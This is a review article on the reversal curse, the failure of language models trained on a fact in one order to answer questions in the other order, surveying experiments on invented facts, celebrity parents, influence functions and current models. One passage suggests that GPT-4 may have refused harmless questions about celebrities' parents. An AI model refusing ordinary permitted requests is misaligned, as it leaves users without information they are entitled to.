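# The reversal curse and the one-directional storage of facts in language models

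## What does it mean to store a fact in one direction?

The reversal curse is a failure of generalisation in which a language model trained on a fact in one order often cannot answer a valid question that runs in the other order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 who Tom Cruise's mother was, and it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it did not name Tom Cruise. Both questions depend on the same fact and differ only in which person they name. Berglund and colleagues suspected that the training text contained few sentences that name the mother before the son.

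The pair is now a poor test, because papers on the reversal curse print it in both orders and newer models may have trained on those papers. But the failure still occurs in models newer than GPT-4. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trained Qwen-3.5 4B, a small recent model, on parent–child pairs in one order. The model then correctly answered at least 99 per cent of questions in that order and at most 3 per cent in the other.

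### Source and target, subject and object

The *source* is the entity that came first in the training sentence, and the *target* is the one that came second. A *forward query* gives the source and asks for the target, following the training order. A *reverse query* gives the target and asks for the source. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) makes explicit that these labels stay fixed across queries, so the source keeps its label even when it is the answer.

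*Subject* and *object* are parts of a fact, whatever sentence expresses it. Researchers often write a fact as a triple (subject, relation, object). *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the example (Paris, capital of, France). A triple doesn't specify word order, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has Paris as its capital" both express this one. Paris is the subject in both cases, but the source is Paris in the first sentence and France in the second. "What is the capital of France?" is therefore a reverse query for a model trained on the first sentence and a forward query for a model trained on the second.

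The distinction matters because the relation does not decide which questions a model can answer. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, using LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They took 1,513 pairs of a celebrity (A) and a parent (B), and trained a separate copy of the model on each of four wordings: "A's father is B", "A is B's child", "B is A's father" and "B's child is A", with "mother" for "father" where needed. They then tested each copy on eight questions, four that named the child and four that named the parent.

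The copy trained on "A's father is B" scored between 92 and 99.8 per cent when the question gave the child, and below 10 per cent when it gave the parent. The copy trained on "B is A's father" scored 94 to 99 per cent given the parent and below 7 per cent given the child. Both wordings use the word "father" and differ only in the order of the names. Changing the relation word but keeping the order had much less effect. The copy trained on "A is B's child" still did far better given the child, though its score dropped to between 63 and 79 per cent on questions that asked for a "father" or "mother", since its training sentence did not specify which parent B was.

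The direction in which a model stores a fact therefore follows the order of the sentence. If every sentence in an experiment puts the subject first, the source is always the subject, so a finding about sources can easily be mistaken for a finding about subjects.

### How a model turns text into a prediction

A language model works on *tokens*, the words and word fragments into which software cuts a text. A name like Mary Lee Pfeiffer takes several. An *autoregressive model* learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text accordingly, as a product of such predictions:

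P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Such a product is called a *factorization*. Other factorizations are also valid, such as one that runs from the last token to the first, but autoregressive models learn the left-to-right one.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The *input embedding* is a table with one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. Each position in the text starts with the vector of its own token, and each layer then adds two further vectors to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, put the step from one layer to the next as

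h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + feed-forward

where h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. Papers call this running sum the *residual stream*.

*Attention* moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position in the text, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A *causal mask* blocks every later position, so the model cannot look up the token it has to predict. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that, as a result, only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from the vector at that position.

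The *feed-forward layer*, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted it as a memory with many entries, each made of a *key* and a *value*. The more closely the incoming vector matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output. In the upper layers of the model they examined, the values favoured the tokens that had followed the matching pattern in training far more often than chance. Each entry leads from key to value and has no built-in path from the value back to the key.

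After the last layer, a second table, the *output unembedding*, converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the *weights*, the model's learned numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

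A language model uses tokens in two roles, as input and as output. When it learns from "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it predicts "Mary" using the input embeddings of "Tom" and "Cruise" and the output unembedding of "Mary". The reverse query uses the input embeddings of the mother's name and the output unembeddings of the son's.

### Knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt

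The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights. A fact in the prompt is much easier to reverse. Berglund and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with prompts that contained three worked examples, an invented statement such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of …", and a question asking who that director was. The models answered correctly in at least 96 per cent of cases, whichever order the statement was in.

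That result rules out the simple explanation that the models could not handle inverse relations at all. The two tasks still differ, because a model can attend to a name in the prompt but has to produce the name itself when the fact is stored only in its weights. Jeon and colleagues apply the same distinction to step-by-step reasoning, which can help a model use evidence it already has available but does not guarantee that the model will retrieve that evidence from its weights.

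### Which facts have a reverse

Papers usually write the training sentence as "A is B" and the reverse as "B is A". This shorthand is imprecise, because swapping two names doesn't always give a valid statement. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact definition, in which a relation R is a set of ordered pairs (a, b) and its inverse R⁻¹ links the same pairs from b to a. A reverse query supplies b, and the model has to give the a that R⁻¹ links to it.

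Every relation has an inverse, but asking about the inverse is not always a fair test of a model. Many people are tall, so a model that has learned "John is tall" makes no mistake if it fails to answer "John" to "Who is tall?" "Alice likes Bob" implies that Alice is among the people who like Bob, but not that Bob likes Alice.

Even a valid inverse may have many right answers. Xu and colleagues sort relations by how many subjects and objects they link. "Capital of" is one-to-one, so the question has a single answer in both directions. "Developed" is one-to-many. Apple developed many products, but "Who developed the iPhone?" has one answer. "Written by" is many-to-one, so the reverse question can have several right answers. A model that has learned that Kafka wrote *The Trial* may complete "Kafka has written" with *The Castle* and be right. For such relations, Xu and colleagues ask for a yes-or-no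 judgement instead, such as "Did Kafka write *The Trial*?"

The Tom Cruise example has this weakness, since a mother can have several children. To account for this, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question about a parent's child ten times and counted a success if it named the right celebrity at least once. Their invented facts avoid the problem because each description is meant to fit exactly one person.

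*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules (2025)* raises a more general objection, that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. For example, "night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that goes on without a break. On this view, there is little reason to expect a model trained on language to treat "is" as an equals sign. This is a fair objection to reading "A is B" as pure identity, which is part of how Berglund and colleagues motivate their work. It is much weaker against a test made of questions, because "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "The film's director was Daphne Barrington" may differ in emphasis but give the same answer to the question of who directed it. Berglund and colleagues also give a reason to expect reversal that does not depend on logic. People who write a fact in one order often write it in the other order too,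 so a model that had learned this regularity should assign the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original.

The opposite error is *over-reversal*, where a model swaps the two entities although the relation does not allow it. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge? (2020)* describes an early case in BERT, a *masked model*, which learns to restore hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. After training on symmetric relations, BERT treated all relations as symmetric. Adding examples of relations that cannot hold in both directions helped little, and BERT still recognised only about 15 per cent of new facts of that type as non-symmetric.

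People make a related mistake in logic puzzles that psychologists call *conversion*. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism (2024)* gives the example that if all students who score above 90 receive an A, it does not follow that everyone with an A scored above 90. A benchmark that contains only valid reversals cannot detect such errors, so a model that swapped names indiscriminately could do very well on it.

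### Two ways to measure the failure

*Exact-match accuracy* is the share of queries for which the model's answer matches the expected string. Experimenters usually have the model output its most probable token at every step, and some, like Jeon and colleagues, ignore capital letters and stray spaces. Descriptions are harder to match than names, since a good paraphrase of a description counts as wrong. But when the training sentence runs from a name to a description, the answer to the reverse query is the name, so strict scoring cannot explain a reverse score near zero. The relevant baseline is random guessing, which would be right 3.3 per cent of the time with 30 names in the data set.

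A model could fail on exact match and still have learned something, if the right name had become more probable without becoming the most probable. The other standard measure looks for this. It compares the *log-probability* of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name:

log P(correct name | description) against log P(random name | description)

The random name has to come from the same training data, because training on a name can make it more probable after almost any prompt. Only an advantage over another name from that data points to a link with this particular description. Berglund and colleagues averaged the values over ten prompts per fact, none of which the model had trained on, and found no detectable advantage for the correct name. This result is stronger evidence of failure than a zero on exact match, but the test would not detect an association inside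 the network that didn't affect the output.

Exact-match scoring tests *free recall*, in which the model produces an answer without being shown it. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions include the answer in the prompt, so a correct response does not show that the model could have produced the answer unaided.

### Discovery

Three groups reported the effect independently in August and September 2023. In August, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) described it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, having come across it while estimating how much individual training passages contribute to a model's output. Passages in the same order as the query contributed far more than passages in the opposite order. In September, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts and named the effect the reversal curse. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu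 and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies and called the missing ability "inverse search". Their paper had circulated inside Meta since 18 September and came out on the 25th, a few days after Berglund and colleagues' paper.

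## What happens when a model learns a fact in one order only?

To test whether a model can reverse a fact, an experimenter has to know every order in which the model has seen it. Nobody can be sure of this for a model trained on much of the internet, so a difference in accuracy between questions about celebrities and questions about their parents is only suggestive evidence of the cause. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing facts and writing each one in a chosen order. They then use these facts to *fine-tune* an existing model (train it a little further) or to train a new one from scratch.

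### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on facts about fictitious people. They used GPT-4 to write pairs of names and descriptions, then randomly split the pairs into three sets of 30. In the first set, the name came before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of …"). In the second, the description came first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"). The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that facts can be reversed, but this did not help the models reverse facts from the first two sets.

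Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 short documents. The paraphrases kept the order but varied the wording, because earlier work had found that models use a fact more flexibly after seeing it phrased in many ways. Berglund and colleagues tested every fact from the first two sets with ten prompts the model had not seen. The table gives the exact-match accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion weights) and for a later run of the smallest (350 million weights) on more data.

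| Model and data | Order in training | Forward query | Reverse query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, 30 facts per set | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 175B, 30 facts per set | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3 350M, 100 facts per set | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 350M, 100 facts per set | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The low forward scores in the name-first rows come partly from the strict scoring of descriptions. The larger data set used 100 paraphrases per fact, so a correct answer could differ from the expected wording in more ways. Strict scoring of descriptions does not explain the low reverse scores in those rows.

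Changing the learning rate and batch size did not help. Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7b, a model from Meta, and reverse accuracy stayed near zero in all of them. Model size made no visible difference either, although the largest GPT-3 has 500 times as many weights as the smallest. The result from the larger data set, with 40,000 documents, is weaker evidence because they trained only one model on it.

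### Why the scores fall below chance

Random guessing would score 3.3 per cent, so a score of 0.0 needs a separate explanation. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found one in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), when they repeated the experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. For each description, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the correct name and three wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the correct name the highest probability about as often as chance would predict. Afterwards it almost never did, because whatever the description, it always gave higher probabilities to names that had come second in training, and so had been targets, than to names that had only come first.

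Jeon and colleagues showed the same effect in a one-layer autoregressive toy model. Each training sequence contained a lower-case letter, its paired capital somewhere after it, and zeros everywhere else. The model scored over 99 per cent in the trained order and exactly 0 in the reverse order. But only zeros follow a capital in these sequences, so a model that fits the data perfectly must give the lower-case letter zero probability after a capital, and therefore fail the reverse query.

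A reverse score of zero therefore reflects both the lack of a usable link from the description to the name and a learned preference for other names. That preference could hide a weak link. Berglund and colleagues tested for such a link by comparing the log-probabilities of the correct name and a random name. They ran the test on four sizes of GPT-3, each fine-tuned three times, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven runs, the correct name was slightly less probable on average than the random one. In one run of the largest model, for example, the correct name's average log-probability was −10.47, compared with −10.28 for the random name.

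The runs all used the same 30 facts, so eleven out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds. The random names also came from the fine-tuning data, which included names the model had practised as targets, and the preference that Lampinen and colleagues found would favour those names. With only 30 facts, the test could easily miss a small advantage for the correct name, but it does rule out one large enough to be useful.

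Another of Berglund and colleagues' tests avoids the problem of comparing different names. They trained Llama-7b on 30 wordings of the single fact about Daphne Barrington, then measured how well it predicted her name after her own description and after unrelated descriptions. A general preference for or against her name would affect both measurements equally. Averaged over ten runs, the model predicted her name about equally well in both cases. However, they used *prompt tuning*, which doesn't change the model's weights and adjusts only a few vectors placed in front of the text. The test therefore shows that the failure also occurs with another training method, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary fine-tuning stores in the weights.

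### Reversed instructions

The same researchers also ran an experiment with facts that were not about people. They wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", and turned each pair into an instruction. One data set put the question first, as "Answer X with Y", and the other put the answer first, as "Answer with Y when you see X". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed directly by its answer, so that the models could learn what the instructions were for. The test used the remaining 100 questions.

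Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights all answered more than 80 per cent of these questions correctly after training on question-first instructions, and less than 7 per cent after training on answer-first ones. Picking trained answers at random would score below 7 per cent, but the answers are related in meaning to their questions, so a model that gives any plausible answer from its training will sometimes be right. During answer-first training, accuracy fluctuated between 0 and 7 per cent and never settled at a higher level.

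This experiment also avoids the objection about treating "is" as an equals sign, because an instruction to answer a question in a particular way does not equate the question with the answer. The models still followed the instruction only when it gave the question before the answer.

### Biographies learned from scratch

Fine-tuning changes a model that has already been trained on a large amount of text, and the new facts make up a tiny part of what it has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li removed this complication by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their date of birth, city of birth, university, main subject, employer and place of work in six sentences.

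The researchers first made sure that the models could recall the facts in the trained order. A model trained on one biography per person, then fine-tuned to answer questions, got only 9.7 per cent right about people left out of the fine-tuning. A model trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, got more than 96.6 per cent right. The second kind of model had clearly stored the facts in a form it could retrieve, as long as the question gave the person's name.

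The test of inverse search gave the facts and asked for the name. It used five sets of clues:

- the date of birth
- the date and city of birth
- the university, subject and employer
- those three and the city of birth
- all six facts

For each set, they asked for the first name in one task and the full name in another, which made ten tasks. Some questions had more than one right answer, since people can share a birthday. In the easiest task, the model was given all six facts and had to produce only the first name. The data had 400 first names, so a random guess would be right 0.25 per cent of the time.

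Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on reverse questions with correct answers for half of the 100,000 people, then tested them on the other half. Unfamiliarity with this type of question therefore could not explain a failure on the test. In one version of the experiment, they fine-tuned the models on the questions after training on the biographies. In another, they mixed the questions with the biographies from the start, a method that had raised accuracy on forward questions to over 85 per cent even with a single biography per person.

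Accuracy on the reverse questions was virtually zero in both versions, even on the easiest task. Rewriting the biographies in up to five ways, shuffling their sentences or repeating the full name in each sentence did not raise it. The result was the same for the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs, for models 5.5 times as large, and for data sets of up to five million people.

Accuracy rose when Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies that opened with "The person was born on …" and named the person only in the second sentence, the third sentence or at the very end. As they point out, this is no longer inverse search. The clues now come before the name, so a question that gives the clues is a forward query. The result is still a useful control, because it shows that models of this kind can learn to find a name from a set of clues, and that the questions themselves did not cause the earlier failures.

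Repeating the full name in every sentence of a biography did not help, even though the name then came after most of the clues. A sentence about the person's birthday, for example, could be followed by one that opened with the name. This probably failed because the model could copy the name from earlier in the biography instead of working it out from the birthday. The clues had to come before the *first* mention of the name, where there was nothing to copy.

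Step-by-step reasoning, or *chain of thought*, helped with other tasks in the same paper. After practice on 10,000 people, a model correctly identified whether someone was born in an even-numbered month 76 per cent of the time when it answered at once, and 94 per cent when it first wrote down the month. Writing down the month is itself a forward query, from name to month. Inverse search has no such intermediate step, because the question already contains the facts and only the name is missing. Allen-Zhu and Li tested step-by-step answers on the biographies only for classification and comparison, so their results do not show how much the method could help with a reverse question.

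The paper concludes that generative language models of any size cannot perform inverse search. The evidence is very strong for the models it tested, but applying the conclusion to every size is an extrapolation, because the largest of these models were still small by 2023 standards and the biographies were built from templates.

### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model might fail on the reverse query because it never learned that "son of" is the inverse of "father of". In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families to separate this explanation from one based on the order in which a fact is stated. For most families, the text stated both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", so the models could learn how the two relations correspond. For the test families,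 it stated only the first.

Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but A still comes before B, as in the training sentence. In the best settings, the models answered more than 95 per cent of such questions correctly. Accuracy was far lower on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which use the relation stated in the training sentence but put B before A. So the models had learned what the inverse relation meant and could use it, as long as the names stayed in the trained order.

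Zhu and colleagues also included relations like "friend", where the same word works both ways and there is no inverse to learn. Accuracy fell just as much when the question reversed the names. But for people's jobs, the training text used both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"), and the models answered about equally well in either direction. These results agree with Guo and colleagues' findings on four wordings of the parent relation. They also show that the failure persists in a model whose entire training is known and which has demonstrably learned the inverse.

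### Random strings

Apart from the one-layer toy model, these experiments all used English sentences, and regularities in English might favour one direction. Some kinds of word tend to come first, and some names or phrases are more common than others. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, removed these regularities by replacing facts with pairs of random strings. Each string had eight characters, drawn with equal probability from 26 letters and ten digits, so it had no grammar, meaning or familiar parts.

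Every string A belonged to exactly one string B, but each B belonged to K different strings A. Predicting B from A therefore has one right answer, while predicting A from B has K equally good ones. Even a perfect model has to spread its probability over those K answers, which sets a minimum for its *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the string in the data:

minimum loss from A to B = 0

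minimum loss from B to A = ln K

Sahasrabudhe subtracted this minimum from the observed loss so that the harder direction would not look worse just because it has more answers. The remainder is the *excess loss*, measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The table compares a small GPT-2, trained from scratch, with an MLP, a simple network without attention that predicts all eight characters at once.

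| Answers per B (K) | GPT-2, A to B | GPT-2, B to A | Gap for GPT-2 | Gap for MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Sahasrabudhe attributes the gap at K = 5 and K = 8 to the transformer's left-to-right design and links it to the reversal curse. The link is weak because each direction had its own training run, in which the model practised the task that the loss measured. The experiment shows how hard each direction is to learn, whereas the reversal curse is a model's failure to use in one direction what it learned in the other. The facts in the other experiments are also mostly one-to-one, as in the K = 1 case, where the gap is zero. Even that result means little, because the model's excess loss of 3.60 shows that it had learned neither direction well.

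It is also doubtful that the gap is built into the architecture. With 40,000 pairs and K = 5, a model that predicts B has to learn only 8,000 different strings, while one that predicts A has to learn 40,000. The loss from A to B fell steeply as K rose and the number of different B strings shrank, which suggests that the amount to memorise matters a lot. The small gap for the MLP counts against this, but the MLP also had a learning rate ten times higher and two and a half times as many passes through the data. When Sahasrabudhe started from a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, the gap shrank to 0.06 nats at K = 5 and B to A was slightly better at K = 8, which should not happen if the architecture causes the gap.

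### Newer models and connected facts

Berglund and colleagues' first experiment used few facts, invented people and only about ten passes through the data. Later work has addressed much of this limitation. The biographies cover millions of people, and Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned newer models for 150 passes. They used the parent–child pairs and T-REx, a collection of facts stored as triples. On T-REx, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Qwen-3.5 4B scored between 87 and 100 per cent in the trained order and no more than 2.8 per cent in the other. The highest reverse score of any autoregressive model in their comparison was 15.9 per cent, for LLaMA-3.1 on one of the two parent–child tasks. Those pairs come from a list of real celebrities, so the model may have known some of them beforehand. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports the same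 failure in Llama-3.2 1B, whose reverse accuracy stayed at zero after training on husband–wife and parent–child facts in one order.

A more serious limitation is that nothing else in the training data depends on these facts, such as whether Daphne Barrington directed a film. To see what happens when facts support each other, Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the real nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words. They spread the facts over 2,200 short articles and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them. This time the model did better than chance on reversed facts.

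Their explanation is that other facts can link the two indirectly. Suppose a model has read that birds include eagles and must judge whether eagles are a type of bird. If it has also read that eagles have wings, it can connect eagles to birds through wings, without reversing the original sentence. The test asked the model to compare given answers, which is easier than free recall, and the model still did substantially better when the articles were in its prompt. But ordinary text is full of such connections, and experiments on isolated facts deliberately exclude them. The near-zero scores in those experiments apply to facts that nothing else in the training text helps the model reach.

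## Do models trained on ordinary text show the same gap?

Real facts often appear several times in ordinary text, sometimes with the names in the other order, so a model may answer a reverse query because it has seen the reverse sentence. The fine-tuning experiments therefore cannot show how large the gap is in practice, and researchers have to test models on real facts to find out.

### Celebrities and their parents

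Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mothers and fathers of the 1,000 most popular people on the film database IMDb. GPT-4 named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of a celebrity and a parent. When the researchers gave it the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent of the pairs.

The 33 per cent comes from the lenient scoring, in which one right answer in ten tries was enough. A chart in the same paper shows 28 per cent, which is probably the average over the ten tries, since the chart shows that average for GPT-3.5.

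The 79 per cent is a share of all the parents, while the 33 per cent is a share of the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs, its score for naming the parent is 100 per cent by construction. This selection exaggerates the gap, because the test left out any pair that GPT-4 could answer only from parent to child. The list of parents also came from GPT-4, so any parent it got wrong would count as a failure to name the child.

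The researchers repeated the test on Llama-1 models, measuring the probability each model gave to the correct name. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. The selection of pairs matters less here because it did not depend on Llama's answers. It could still have some effect, since facts that GPT-4 knew in one direction are probably easier for other models in that direction too.

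### Refusals, siblings and rare names

The order of the training text is only one possible explanation for these results. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could have led it to decline harmless questions about celebrities' parents. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if GPT-4 did not know, and an example of that answer. But the Llama-1 models also showed the gap, and they were base models, which had no further training to follow instructions or withhold information. Refusals therefore can't explain the whole gap, although they may have lowered GPT-4's score.

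GPT-4 may also have named one of the celebrity's siblings. Allowing ten tries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. But the celebrity is usually the child that people write about most, so siblings are unlikely to account for most of the failures.

The rarity of the parents' names is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Far more text mentions Tom Cruise than his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so a model asked about her may have seen her name too seldom to link it to anything. Trouble producing rare names would not by itself explain the gap, because GPT-4 was better at naming the parent than the child.

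He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tested the effect of rarity on OLMo 2, a family of models from the research institute Ai2. They chose it because Ai2 also publishes Dolma, an 11-terabyte training corpus where they could count how often each name occurs. They used four relations that hold in both directions, such as being married, and asked the models to accept or reject true statements with the names in either order. They tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact and counted the fact as recognised if the model accepted any of them. The table gives the percentage of facts that the 32-billion-weight model recognised. "Common" means at least 100,000 mentions and "rare" at most 1,000.

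| Relation | Common name first | Rare name first | Both common, original order | Both common, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9 | 45.0 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Sibling of | 78.6 | 67.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Twin town of | 17.6 | 11.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| Borders | 14.7 | 14.1 | 67.4 | 67.6 |

The model did better with the common name first for three of the four relations, and the order made no significant difference when both names were common. It still did better with the common name first when the source database listed the rare name first. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 showed a similar pattern, although nobody outside the companies that trained them knows how much of their training text overlaps with Dolma.

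This is good evidence that rarity matters, but weaker evidence that rarity explains the reversal curse. All the scored statements were true, so a model that is more likely to say yes when a sentence opens with a familiar name would produce some of the same pattern. The questions also contained both names, so they did not test free recall.

Rarity and order are also hard to separate. He et al. suggest that writers tend to put well-known names first, as the subject of the sentence. A rare name would then be a poor cue partly because it seldom comes before the common one. The celebrity test cannot distinguish these explanations, since the celebrity's name is more common and probably also comes first more often. Experiments on invented facts show that order alone can cause a failure, but not how much of GPT-4's failure it caused.

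### Estimating the effect of a single training text

A different approach asks which training texts a model's answer depends on. An *influence function* estimates how the answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given text. Retraining the model for every text would cost far too much, so the method works from the finished model:

influence of text z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

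Here θ stands for the weights, f for the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and L(z, θ) for the loss on the text z. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, so training on z pushes the weights in the direction −∇L. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the total loss. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the push in directions where a change would quickly make the model worse on its other training data. The influence is large when the remaining push makes the answer more probable.

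Grosse and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. One query was "The first President of the United States was", with "George Washington" as the answer. In the most influential passages, the office consistently came before the name.

They then wrote their own training texts about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording the sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came after the office. Putting the name first reduced the influence considerably. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. They got the same result with an invented fact about the composition of a substance called gleem.

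The effect extends to translation. When the largest model was asked to translate English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential texts had English followed by Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the languages reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, it fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence may not have depended on the English.

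These scores depend on several approximations. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Large models never reach that point, so Grosse and colleagues estimated the response to a small change near the final weights. They approximated the Hessian by treating the layers as independent, included only the weights of the feed-forward layers, and searched only part of the training data. They also warn that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes during training, which a local estimate would miss.

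In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because of approximation errors and partly because a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust the exact scores, but it matters less when comparing two texts with the same content in a different order, because the errors would have to favour one order consistently to distort the result. The comparison also agrees with the fine-tuning experiments, which don't rely on these approximations.

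### Why scale does not close the gap by itself

If a model needs to see both orders, a larger and more varied training corpus should help. Under the forum post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, a commenter defending the research argued that many facts appear in both directions during training, so the reversal curse is probably not a big problem in practice. The commenter added that nobody had noticed it before. Another commenter came to doubt that it was a problem for language models at all.

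This is plausible for well-known facts, but most facts are not well known. Word and name frequencies roughly follow *Zipf's law*, by which the hundredth most common item occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one, so a few names get a large share of the mentions and a great many get few. He and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the English names they looked up occurred fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma, and only about 5 per cent occurred more than 100,000 times. Sentences that link two particular names are rarer than mentions of either name.

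A fact that a corpus states only a few times may never appear in the less usual word order. If one in ten sentences about a fact uses that order, independently of the others, the probability that n sentences all use the usual order is 0.9ⁿ. This is about 0.003 per cent for a fact stated 100 times, but 59 per cent for a fact stated five times. More text repeats facts already in the corpus, but it also adds new facts that appear only a few times. Training a larger model on the same text adds no sentences in the less usual order.

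Berglund and colleagues make the same argument less formally. They accept that large training sets may hide the reversal curse, but expect it to remain for information that rarely appears in reverse order. So the gap could be large for most of the facts a model has learned, even if it is small for the questions people usually ask.

### Current models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurement in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The order of the two entities in the Wikipedia passage determined which question counted as forward and which as reverse. The models had no web access or other tools, and in the basic condition they answered without reasoning first.

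The main comparison used only facts that a model had evidently stored, because it could supply the target when given the part of the passage before it. On these facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of forward queries and 74 per cent of reverse queries. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. The gap is far smaller than in the celebrity test, but the tests are too different to show how much models have improved.

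Several of the earlier objections apply less to this experiment. Calderon and colleagues used web searches to find questions with more than one right answer and discarded them. Testing only stored facts favours the forward direction, because the test used to select those facts also asks for the target. But reverse queries were still substantially harder when the researchers included all the facts. The gap also remained when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people.

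Other features of the test may make the gap look smaller than it is. Training texts outside Wikipedia may state the same fact in the opposite order, which would turn some "reverse" queries into forward ones. The researchers also had to add details to some reverse questions so that each had only one answer. For example, several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question asking for one of them also named its director, which gives the model another way to find the film.

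The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions, and nine models did better on the reverse version. This does not contradict He and colleagues' results on rare names, because their models judged one statement at a time. A general tendency to say yes can affect those judgments, but it makes no difference in multiple choice, where the model compares several answers.

Scale changed the kind of errors models made more than it reduced their number. As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share they had stored but could not reliably recall, even with reasoning, rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Small models most often failed in both directions. Larger models most often failed only on the reverse query, as they did for 40 to 50 per cent of the facts they did not reliably know.

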